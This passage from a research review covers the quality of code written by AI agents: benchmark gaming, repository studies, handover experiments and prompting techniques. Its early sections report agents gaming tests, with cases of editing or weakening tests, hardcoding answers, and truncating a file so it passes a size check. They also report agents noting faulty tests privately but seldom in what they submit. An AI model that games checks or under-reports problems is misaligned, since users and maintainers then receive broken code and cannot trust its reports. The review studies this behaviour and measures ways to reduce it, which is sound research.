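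That last question is about what the code does, so answering it doesn't require guessing at intentions. But a clumsy, honest fix can be counted as gaming. The paper describes about five of its judgements on weakened tests as borderline, because the agent may have updated a test to match its own mistaken fix. Gabor and colleagues handle this problem by putting heuristic solutions in a separate category. If those counted as gaming, Claude Sonnet 4's gaming rate on the sound problems would rise from 2.1% to 22.8%.

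Far more passing programs break some requirement than auditors can confirm as gaming. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 4,487 passing submissions by frontier models on five benchmarks. For each one, an agent listed the task's requirements, looked for one the program might have missed and wrote a new test for it. The reference solution had to pass this test and the submission had to fail it. A second agent then checked that the task description required the tested behaviour.

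By this method, 34.4% of the passing submissions violated a requirement. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were written from scratch to avoid such gaps. The causes can be very different. In one DeepSWE task, an agent plainly gamed the test. It had to make a compressed file smaller than an earlier version, so it cut off the end of the data, which passed the size check but made the file invalid. In another, an agent's code for assigning values to part of a list had an ordinary bug that appeared only when the new values came from the same list.

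Yao and colleagues do not divide the 34.4% between such causes, so it is an upper limit on successful gaming among these submissions, as far as the new tests could detect it. They also raise an intermediate possibility, that an agent may recognise an unstated requirement but skip it because test-based rewards give no credit for behaviour the tests leave out. The finished program would look the same as if the agent had overlooked the requirement.

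ImpossibleBench largely avoids the question of whether an agent gamed a test or made an honest mistake, because an honest mistake is unlikely to produce a program that passes a test contradicting the specification. But it measures only how agents respond to such tests, and an agent that never games them could still fill a repository with catch-all exception handlers that hide errors.

### Letting agents report a broken test

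Much gaming occurs when the tests are wrong, so one remedy is to give the agent an alternative when it finds a bad test. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a conflicting SWE-bench task by asking for human help. GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested the idea on newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Eight models attempted each of EvilGenie's nine flawed problems five times under every condition. Some runs included a tool for reporting a defect, some a written policy against editing tests or hardcoding answers, and some both.

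| Condition | Runs with gaming (of 360) | Gaming rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85 | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 54 | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 35 | 9.7% |
| Both | 19 | 5.3% |

Adding one sentence against gaming, without the tool or the policy document, reduced the rate to 16.9%. With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped gaming entirely, and the other two, both Gemini models, accounted for all 19 remaining cases. The share of correct solutions hardly changed, from 50.6% with neither measure to 52.5% with both.

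The reports were also useful for repairing the tests, since 153 of the 154 that agents filed correctly identified the defect. Without a dedicated channel for reports, maintainers would miss much of this information. Across the whole experiment, agents raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or comments in 44% of runs, but mentioned one in the submitted solution in only 12%.

The 23.6% is not a typical rate for current models. Gomez left out six other models because they gamed fewer than 8% of runs to begin with, and all nine problems had known defects. The definition of gaming was also strict enough that 70 of the 193 runs counted as gaming were ones in which the agent edited a test file but submitted a correct program. The tool's separate effect is uncertain because the prompt that introduced it also told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests.

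## Measurements from real repositories

Code in real repositories reflects people's judgement as well as the model's tendencies, because people choose which tasks to give a coding agent, correct its work and decide what to keep. Projects that use AI heavily also differ from other projects in many ways, which makes differences in their code hard to interpret. The most reliable studies follow the same projects before and after they adopt an AI tool.

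### Projects before and after adopting an AI tool

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Developers can give Cursor standing instructions in a `.cursorrules` file, and some save that file in the project's repository. The date it first appears shows roughly when the project adopted Cursor. The researchers found 806 GitHub projects with such files and at least ten stars. Most had adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and half had three contributors or fewer.

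Warnings pile up in any growing project, so comparing these projects before and after adoption would not be enough. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which removes the change seen in similar projects over the same months. For comparison, they picked 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but used the same programming languages and had been about as active. Suppose warnings rise from 200 to 300 in the adopting projects and from 200 to 230 in the others. These are increases by factors of 1.5 and 1.15, so the estimated effect of adoption is 1.5/1.15 ≈ 1.30, or a 30% rise.

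This estimate is right only if, without adoption, the adopters would have followed the same trend as the comparison projects. Nobody can check that directly, but the two groups followed similar trends in the months before adoption.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to agents that open pull requests themselves. It separated 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI editor use from 117 that had already used one. Both studies measured quality with SonarQube. Complexity here means cognitive complexity, a score for how hard a program's branching is to follow, summed over the whole project. Figures in brackets are small enough, given their uncertainty, that they could be due to chance.

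| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | (+3%) | +36% | (+3%) |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +77% | (−6%) |
| Static analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | (+19%) |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Share of duplicated lines | (+7%) | (+8%) | (−1%) |

The gain in speed from Cursor lasted two months. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as they would have without it, but from the third month there was no significant difference. The extra warnings and complexity remained after the speed gain ended.

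Warnings and complexity are totals, so they rise as a project grows. He and colleagues therefore fitted a second model that controls for the project's size and its figures for the previous month. In that model Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, which suggests that projects gained warnings mainly because they gained code. Complexity still rose by 9%, which is better evidence that the code itself was more complicated. The 9% is not directly comparable with the 42% in the table, because it is the effect within one month, given the previous month's complexity, and could build up over time.

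The researchers also argue that the added complexity slows later work. In their model, output varies with complexity to the power −0.718, so doubling the complexity cuts the lines added the next month by 39% (2^−0.718 = 0.61). The paper gives the drop as 64.5%, but that is the gain the formula predicts from halving the complexity. A 42% rise in complexity would cut output by about 22%, far too little to cancel the initial surge. He and colleagues think many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Some of the speed gain remained in the months when developers were still editing their Cursor instructions.

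Developers of the comparison projects may have used GitHub Copilot or a chatbot without leaving any trace, so the study measures what Cursor added to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025. It also misses projects that used Cursor without saving a Cursor file. When the researchers looked only at projects where the people editing the Cursor files had written at least 80% of the commits, the rises in warnings and complexity were larger, as one would expect if Cursor caused them.

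The results for agents are less certain. In projects that already had an AI editor, complexity was significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so the agents cannot have caused all of the 43% rise. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), Larsen and Moghaddam instead counted architectural smells, which are problems in how the parts of a system depend on one another, and found no change after Java projects adopted agents. Agents could make individual functions harder to follow without affecting the overall design.

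### Tracing code to an AI tool

Studies of adoption measure whole projects, so they cannot identify which lines a model wrote. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 individual commits from 6,299 projects that name an AI tool, covering GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. They identified these commits by the author name, a known email address or a "Co-authored-by" line in the commit message.

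These labels are reliable where they exist. Two of the researchers checked a random sample, and all 99 commits they could verify involved the named tool. But a commit that names Claude can include the developer's own edits, and a developer who accepts a suggestion in an editor or pastes code from a chat window usually leaves no trace of the tool. The study's data therefore over-represents agents that label their commits and developers who keep those labels.

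Liu and colleagues ran static analysers on each file before and after the commit and counted a new issue only if it was on a line the commit had changed. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, and these commits introduced 17.5 issues each on average. Of the 484,366 issues in total, 89% were code smells. The researchers judged about 86% of a sample of these issues to be real.

The most common finding was an exception handler that catches too much, with 41,374 cases. In the web-archiving program ArchiveBox, Claude Code wrapped the code that loads a data file in a handler that ignored every error. The developers corrected this within hours. In another project, Firecrawl, Devin passed a variable it had never defined. This crashed the program whenever that line ran, and the bug stayed for 42 days.

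AI-labelled commits also removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 security issues for each one they fixed. Both comparisons somewhat overstate the fixes, because an issue counted as fixed if it disappeared from the file, even when the commit had only deleted the code containing it.

Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the issues they could follow were still present in the latest version of the project. They describe this as lasting debt, but the share hardly depends on age. It is 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If developers removed issues at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones would be left. More likely, most issues disappear soon after they are introduced and the rest stay, although the age groups also come from different mixes of projects. The study cannot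 show whether issues from AI tools last longer than those from people. It has no human comparison because the researchers could not be sure that any unlabelled commit was written without AI.

### Comparing AI code with older human code

In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared AI-generated code with human-written code. They searched GitHub for comments in which developers credit a model, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and worked out which function or file each comment referred to. For each piece of AI code, they chose up to two pieces of similar length from the same project, written before the project's first known use of AI. This gave them 36,855 functions and other small units, plus 7,471 whole files. In manual checks, 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files matched the description in the comment.

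The AI code and the human code had similar structure. Many of the differences were statistically significant because the sample was so large, but almost all were too small to matter in practice. The analyser CodeQL raised fewer alerts on AI code (10.0 per 1,000 lines, compared with 13.6 for human code), but about as many high-risk ones. Duplicates made up 14.3% of lines in the AI code and 27.6% in the human code, and most of that difference came from blocks repeated across files.

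The design of Mao and colleagues' study hides some of the faults that other studies report. They matched the pieces by length, so they could not detect whether a model writes 60 lines where a person would write 12. They found more comments in AI code, but they had selected that code by looking for a comment. Developers who openly credit a model may also check its work more carefully than others do.

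The low duplication is harder to dismiss, since it held up when the researchers used only one human piece for each AI piece. It conflicts with SlopCodeBench, where duplication nearly doubled as agents extended their own programs. The difference may come from the kind of tool. ChatGPT is the most common source in Mao and colleagues' sample, and a chatbot asked for one function is often given little of the project's code to copy from. Agents on SlopCodeBench had access to the whole program they were extending.

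AI code and human code needed similar amounts of further editing in the first week after a commit, but by 30 and 90 days the AI code had received more edits, from more people, and took longer to settle. Most of this extra work was on a small share of the commits. A second developer first edited AI code after 28 days on average, compared with 11 for human code, so the original author tended to look after AI code for longer.

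### How often maintainers accept agents' pull requests

Maintainers accept most of the agent pull requests that researchers have tracked in live projects. Watanabe and colleagues, cited in He and colleagues' Cursor study, found that projects merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. This seems to contradict METR's blind reviews, in which maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests.

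The two figures measure different things. METR's agents had a single attempt, while Liu and colleagues report that people had to revise many of the Claude Code pull requests. In a live project, a developer can also discard a bad result before anyone else sees it, and the agents' work may be easier. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents most often helped with documentation, testing and managing dependencies, the outside packages a project relies on.

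A merge is also weak evidence of quality if nobody reviewed the code closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from AI developers and other organisations working on AI. About 80% of ordinary pull requests had a formal review by someone other than the author, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally rather than pull requests, so a few very active people who skip review may account for it.

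### GitClear's trends

Industry reports cover far more code than any of these studies but have no comparison group. The best known come from GitClear, which sells software for measuring code changes and so benefits from interest in such measurements. *AI is writing more code than ever, but is it good enough?* (Mackay, 2026), an article written for a software-quality company, gives the results of GitClear's June 2026 analysis of 623 million code changes. Between 2023 and 2026, refactoring fell by 70%, duplicated blocks rose by 81% and constructs that mask errors rose by 47%.

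These figures show what changed while AI tools spread, but not whether the tools caused it. The projects in the data, their programming languages and their team sizes may also have changed over the same three years. The Cursor study could separate such changes from the tool's effect because it had a comparison group that would have gone through many of them too. Kadam treats GitClear's work as background, not as evidence for or against any technique.

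A reported fall in refactoring may not mean that developers refactor less. Kadam describes an earlier GitClear analysis that reported refactored code as a share of all changed lines. If the 70% fall is also a fall in share, extra new code could account for most of it. Suppose a team changes 100 lines and 20 of them are refactored. If the team then writes more new code and changes 300 lines in the same time, but still refactors 20, the refactored share drops from 20% to 6.7%, a fall of 67%. The team would still have more code to maintain with the same amount of refactoring.

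GitClear found a rise in duplication, while the Cursor study found no significant change. Both results could be right, because GitClear looks at changes and the Cursor study looked at whole projects. Suppose 10% of a 100,000-line project is duplicated, and developers add 10,000 lines of which 18% are duplicated. Duplication is 80% higher in the new code than in the existing code, but the share for the whole project rises only from 10% to 10.7%, a relative increase of 7%. The Cursor study also estimated a 7% increase, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

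The rise in constructs that hide errors is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that overly broad exception handlers are the most common issue in AI-labelled commits. Neither source compares AI code with human code from the same period, so the link to AI remains a plausible guess.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

The best evidence against a decline in quality comes from a mid-sized software firm whose technical head set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The paper shares three researchers with the Cursor study and also uses difference-in-differences, but this time compares developers who had started using AI with colleagues whose use had not changed.

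Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute only a 46% increase to AI in their main estimate, because output was also rising across the company for other reasons. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier one fell slightly. Among developers who adopted AI, reverts did not increase as a share of their work. After controlling for author, month and size, AI-labelled pull requests were no more likely than others to be merged or rejected. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

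Other figures are less reassuring. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. The company's data do not show whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or for new ones in AI-written code. Human review also thinned out:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
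| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they say that their measures do not capture maintainability and cannot rule out some harm. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it set no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new repositories, where adopting AI raised output by 44%. In repositories from before 2022, the gain was 12% and could have been due to chance.

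### What a revert can detect

Developers revert a change when it breaks something or when they no longer want it. They usually find out quickly, while the change is still easy to undo. Poor design rarely causes trouble that soon. For example, a pricing rule copied into five places does no harm until the rule changes and a developer misses a copy. By then other code depends on all five, so the developer will correct the missed copy and leave the original change in place, and the project's history will show a bug fix rather than a revert.

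A low revert rate is therefore good evidence that new code mostly works, but weak evidence that it is easy to maintain. The rate could also fall without the code getting better, because fewer people read the code and notice problems, or because developers have an agent write a quick fix instead of reverting.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, 32% less often than human ones. Yet after adopting Claude Code, 18 of 20 projects had a larger share of commits described as bug fixes, with a median rise of about 10 percentage points. Claude Code may have introduced more bugs or helped developers fix old ones. The paper leans towards the second explanation, because AI commits came just before human bug fixes to the same file less often than expected by chance.

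### How long merged code lasts

Some researchers measure how long each line survives before someone changes or deletes it, which can reveal rework that was not done through a revert. Popescu and colleagues found that human code lasted longer than code from all five agents they studied, but Xia and Miller found no significant difference overall. Xia and Miller did find that, at any given moment, an agent's line was 49% more likely than a human's to need a corrective change.

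*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much such results depend on method. The study followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways, varying, for example, whether each line or each pull request counted once and whether the comparison stayed within a project.

Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code under almost every method. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as separate evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner. But a single decision can delete a thousand lines in one commit. When the researchers accounted for lines from the same project changing together, only 3 of the 22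 comparisons still showed a difference, no more than would arise by chance.

How long code survives is an ambiguous sign of its quality. A line may last because it is well written, because nobody uses the feature, or because nobody understands it well enough to risk a change. To tell these apart, researchers need to know why developers edit the code, and most guess this from words such as "fix" in the commit message. Rahman and colleagues checked such keyword rules against 618 labels assigned by people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the rules scored 0.38 and language models scored about 0.7, which is about the same as the agreement between two people.

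The conclusion depended on how the changes were labeled. Under the keyword rules, developers modified Devin's code for different reasons than human code, but neither the human labels nor the language models' labels confirmed this. Xia and Miller's finding about corrective changes also depended on how Rahman and colleagues classified the edits. The rise in bug-fix commits after projects adopted Claude Code was measured with keywords too, so it may only reflect agents using the word "fix" more often than people do.

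## Experiments and interviews with the people and agents who inherit the code

In a maintainability experiment, researchers give some developers a program written with AI and others a program written without it, ask everyone to add the same feature, and record how long it takes. This is the most direct test of maintainability because it measures how long the next change takes instead of inferring it from warnings or complexity scores. Researchers also choose the change themselves, whereas in repository studies they usually have to guess why someone changed a line.

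### Handing the code to another developer

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment, run between October 2024 and January 2025. The 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, worked remotely on a small Java web application for finding recipes. In the first phase, participants extended its search function to handle time, producing 39 solutions with AI assistance and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers extended these solutions to handle cost, without AI. The researchers assigned the inherited code at random. 40 developers received AI-assisted code and 35 received unassisted code, and nobody knew the person whose code they inherited.

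The researchers measured the time taken, test coverage (the share of lines that the tests run), and the developers' ratings of their own productivity. They also used CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls as a tool finds more code smells.

| Result of the second phase | AI-assisted code | Unassisted code | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to +38) |
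| Mean CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Mean self-rated productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The interval for time runs from 52% faster to 22% slower than the 173 minutes for unassisted code. The experiment therefore found no sign that AI-assisted code is harder to extend, but it could easily have missed a 20% slowdown.

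The researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with an assumption about the likely effect. They estimated that code from habitual AI users took the next developer 12.6% less time, with an interval from 45% less to 33% more. The probability of any saving was 76%, but it fell below 40% under a pessimistic starting assumption. The result for CodeHealth was steadier. Code started by a habitual AI user ended up scoring 0.10 points higher, though there was a bigger difference (0.16 points) when the first author was an advanced Java programmer rather than a beginner.

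The average CodeHealth also hides some differences in structure. Developers who inherited AI-assisted code more often made an already complex method worse (55% of solutions, against 31% for unassisted code), typically by adding another branch for cost. Those who inherited unassisted code more often passed loose numbers and strings between small methods (26% against 8%), which CodeHealth also penalises.

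In the first phase, developers using AI had a median time 30.7% shorter than the others. That figure is weaker evidence because the AI group was made up of people who preferred to work with AI.

### What the experiment could have missed

Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 developers in the second phase. With 75, they had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. These developers extended only 51 different solutions, so the sample of inherited code was even smaller.

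The times were noisy too. About half of all participants took breaks, and the researchers had to replace many recorded times with the developers' own estimates. Many participants were new to the application's framework or struggled to set it up. One thought the code changes had taken less than five minutes of a 90-minute session. If editing took 20 minutes of a typical 136-minute session, code confusing enough to double the editing time would lengthen the session by only 15%.

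The application started with about 2,500 lines and each solution went through only one handover, so problems caused by code volume had little chance to appear. Four of the AI-assisted developers added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. The largest addition was 10,788 lines, about 90% of it comments, tests and a styling library. Additions this large were rare, and the median AI-assisted solution added fewer lines than the median unassisted one (123 against 166).

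The biggest limitation is that participants mostly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and none of them handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. The first developer had usually guided the code in detail, which happens less when an agent writes a pull request alone. Patel and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written code as starting points for agents. They considered having people make the second change as well, but decided against it because it would have required many developers.

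### What practitioners worry about

Practitioners in workshops held by Sun and colleagues gave a less reassuring view than the experiment. They ranked maintainability and readability first, and warned that generated code could make technical debt build up faster. Yet only 20% of the research that Sun and colleagues reviewed on qualities other than correctness addressed maintainability, compared with 41% for security and 31% for performance. This is probably partly because security and performance are easier to test.

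The workshops were open discussions that began with a presentation of the literature review, so participants heard about the research gap before they named their own priorities. This may have influenced their answers. Their warning about technical debt is a prediction, whereas Borg and colleagues measured an actual handover. The warning and the measured result could both be right if the debt appears only in larger systems or after many changes.

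Other developers had complained about quality before agents became common. *Echoes of AI* summarises a January 2023 survey of 410 developers by Liang and colleagues, in which poor output was among the most common reasons for not using AI assistants. In a survey of 669 users of IBM's assistant, 42.6% felt it made them less effective, but neither survey measured the code.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether models could improve working patches on request. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Reasoner and GPT-4o attempted 300 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. For the issues that all three fixed, each model rewrote its patch four times, once each to improve security, maintainability, running time and memory use. Improving one quality often worsened another.

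The experiment measured maintainability with a static analyser and weighted each finding by its severity and the reliability of the rule that produced it. An error counted five times as much as a recommendation from an equally reliable rule. The size of the trade-off between speed and maintainability therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of weights. Still, a team that asks a model only for faster code may get code that is harder to maintain.

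### Agents in clean and messy code

Some developers object that human readability will matter less once agents do the maintenance. An agent can search thousands of files without tiring, so a tangled function might hardly slow it down. Researchers can test this by giving agents similar tasks in cleaner and messier code.

In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to refactor 5,000 Python contest solutions of 60 to 120 lines. Half were "healthy", with a CodeHealth score of at least 9, and half scored lower. A refactoring counted as broken if the program then failed its tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the agent Claude Code refactored only 1,000 of the files.

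| Model or agent | Broken, healthy code | Broken, unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% |

A fifth mid-sized model, IBM's Granite, showed the same pattern as the first four in the table. The differences for the two Claude systems were not significant. Stronger models may cope better with messy code, but these samples were smaller, and the data are compatible with an advantage of up to seven points for healthy code with Sonnet. Claude Code rarely broke code partly because it attempted only modest changes. It often just renamed variables and tidied the layout, and CodeHealth stayed the same in most of its working refactorings.

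The study does not show that poor structure caused the failures, because the files solve different problems and a difficult problem may need both more tangled code and more delicate edits. CodeHealth was also a poor predictor for individual files. Simple prediction rules based on CodeHealth, length and the model's uncertainty scored at most 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth metric, and one of them also led the *Echoes of AI* study.

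Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, compared an agent's work on the same tasks in clean and messy versions of six repositories. To create the second versions, agents degraded three clean repositories and cleaned up three messy ones, using tests to check that the behaviour stayed the same. One repository had 94 SonarQube issues in its clean version and 2,825 in its messy one. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times in each version, for 660 runs in total.

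Cleaner code made no difference to the agent's success rate. The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the cleaner code and 92.1% in the messier code. But in the cleaner code it read 7.1% fewer tokens, produced 8.5% fewer, and went back 34% less often to files it had already edited.

The token saving is less certain than the single figure suggests. On the 27 tasks that were not controls, the agent read fewer tokens in the cleaner version on 16 and more on 11. With even odds on each task, a split at least that favourable to the cleaner version would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On the six control tasks, where the relevant code was the same in both versions, the agent read 3.8% more tokens in the cleaner repositories, so differences of a few percent can arise even when cleanliness has no effect.

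Two of the tasks suggest why the results vary. In a Java library, the clean-up had replaced two methods of several hundred lines with short ones that called named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In a job-scheduling program, the clean-up had added helpers around the main logic but left that logic unchanged, and the agent read 8% more tokens. Splitting up a function seems to help an agent when it can use the new names to find the code it needs, and otherwise gives it more to read.

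Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, whose product defined "clean" in the experiment. Their finding about success rates still supports the objection, since agents completed the tasks equally well in code with many more warnings. The case for clean code rests on modest evidence that it lowers cost. That evidence is consistent with the rising cost per step in SlopCodeBench, although the programs there were also getting longer.

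### Agents that inherit agents' code

Unlike a deliberately degraded repository, code from an agent may not work. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of bad structure from those of bugs. They built 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent made each of the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier code and once from its own. Five coding systems, each with two models, made 1,996 paired attempts.

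Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. The share of attempts in which they completed it and all earlier tests still passed fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. In two thirds of cases, however, the agent's own code was failing earlier tests before the new task began. When that code passed them all and did not already solve the new task, the agent did about as well as from the developers' code, with a difference of +2.7 points (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1).

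Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave to other agents is mainly failing tests rather than code that is hard to maintain. Their claim to rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point holds only for the stricter measure, which also requires the earlier tests to keep passing. For the new task alone, the difference was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a loss of a few points remains possible.

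Patel and colleagues also used agent-written code that passed its tests, but they found that agents usually did worse with it. Averaged over their four models, the drop was 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring. Pan and colleagues excluded pure refactoring, and their typical change was 17 lines in a project of fewer than 2,000 lines. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and any harm may be greater in the kinds of work that Pan and colleagues left out.

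Patel and colleagues also found a possible cause that complexity scores miss. Agents sometimes changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors, as in this illustration:

```python
limit = config.limit                    # human version
limit = getattr(config, "limit", None)  # agent version
```

The two lines behave identically when the setting exists. When it is missing, the first raises an error and the second continues with an empty value. If a later change relies on the error, it will work with the human version and fail with the agent's. Among tasks where only one starting point led to success, a difference of this kind multiplied the odds that the successful one was the human version by 1.8. Such differences explain only part of the gap, since a language model that examined the failures traced about a fifth of them to this cause.

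Pan and colleagues describe a design fault that the first tests missed. An agent had to make a scheduling library work in Python 3, which no longer has a function called `xrange`. The original developer defined the old name once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the places that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. But code added later in the project's history still used `xrange`, and 8 of 10 tests on an unrelated task failed with the agent's version. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because the people who wrote the later code could rely on the developer's definition. Still, a maintainer would want a fix to cover the whole file because later code might use the old name.

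### People who still have to read the code

Even if agents cope well with messy code, people may still have to approve their changes or take over when they fail. Borg and colleagues worry about "cognitive debt", in which developers save mental effort now but understand their systems less well later. Their main evidence is a study of 54 people writing essays, in which those who used ChatGPT showed less brain activity and remembered less of what they had written. Programming may differ from essay writing. The handover experiment could not test the idea because every second-phase developer was new to the code, so it did not measure the harm to a team that no longer understands its own program.

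AI can also make unfamiliar code easier to understand. Several experienced developers in the first phase said that it helped them learn the Java framework, and two used it only for that and then wrote the feature by hand. Participants mentioned trouble setting up the project 25 times, but only one of those comments came from someone using AI. A maintainer could likewise ask an agent to explain a tangled function, and poor readability would then matter less as long as the explanation was right. In the experiment, though, one developer lost time debugging because Copilot pointed to the wrong problem.

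## Attempts to get better code without retraining the model

The easiest way to try to get cleaner code from a model is to ask for it. If the model then writes clean code, it has the ability and the problem is its default behavior, which would fit the claim that test-based training doesn't reward quality. If asking makes no difference, the model may not be able to write better code, or may not connect the request with the changes it requires.

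### How the techniques work

Kadam compared seven techniques that leave the model itself unchanged, each with a fixed number of calls (requests to the model). With four calls, they work like this:

| Technique | Steps | Use of four calls |
|---|---|---|
| Quality instruction | The prompt names the quality to aim for | Four programs, of which a ranking rule picks one |
| Planning first | The model outlines the program's structure, then writes it | The same |
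| Retrieval | The prompt includes style-guide passages and examples of secure code | The same |
| Analyser loop | Static analysers check the program, and the model fixes up to three findings per round | One draft and up to three revisions |
| Self-refinement | The model criticises its own program, then revises it | One draft, then critique and revision |
| Reviewing agent | The model criticises the program in a separate conversation, in the role of a reviewer, then revises it | The same |
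| Best-of-n sampling | The model answers the plain prompt several times | Four programs, of which the same ranking rule picks one |

The ranking rule discards programs that fail the examples in the task description, then picks the remaining program with the fewest warnings from three analysers, counting serious warnings more heavily. It never uses the hidden tests.

Kadam's analyser loop follows a design from *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025). In each round, the software picks a few warnings by severity from Pylint and the security scanner Bandit, writes them next to the lines they concern and prompts the model for a revision. It rejects any revision that fails a test or worsens the overall score. Over ten rounds with GPT-4o, the share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 45% to 13%, and the pass rate rose by about ten points.

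Other loops combine more kinds of feedback. *LLMLOOP* (2026) first has the model fix compilation errors, then failures of the given tests, then warnings from the analyser PMD. Next, the model writes its own tests. When one fails, the model decides whether to change the program or the test, so it could weaken a correct test instead of fixing a bug. Finally, the system plants small faults in the program and tells the model which ones its tests missed.

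### Four calls against one

A loop of ten rounds uses many more model calls than a single answer, and extra calls can improve the result even without feedback. If 40% of a model's programs for some task are free of warnings, four independent calls produce at least one warning-free program 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of the time, and an analyser can pick it out.

Now suppose a refinement technique also takes four calls and ends with a clean program 70% of the time. That is 30 points better than a single call, but 17 points worse than plain sampling with four calls. In a study that compared the technique only with a single call, the gain from the extra calls would look like a gain from the technique.

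Kadam found that self-refinement produced code with 0.9 to 4.1 fewer maintainability issues per 1,000 lines than a single answer, depending on the model, but 4.2 to 5.4 more than best-of-four sampling.

### Results on four models

Kadam ran the techniques on Claude Opus 5.5, the open model gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Google's Gemma 4, with budgets of up to 16 calls. Three further techniques trained the Gemma models on quality and belong with other attempts to change the reward. These are the results for Opus 5.5, with four calls for everything except the single answer:

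| Technique | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge's score, out of 5 | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 21.4 | 7.68 | 4.30 | 74.9% |
| Quality instruction | 20.0 | 7.53 | 4.42 | 66.9% |
| Planning first | 18.7 | 7.32 | 4.59 | 74.3% |
| Retrieval | 17.3 | 7.66 | 4.52 | 74.8% |
| Analyser loop | 7.8 | 7.75 | 4.53 | 79.9% |
| Self-refinement | 20.5 | 7.54 | 4.31 | 71.7% |
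| Reviewing agent | 17.8 | 7.01 | 4.47 | 73.2% |
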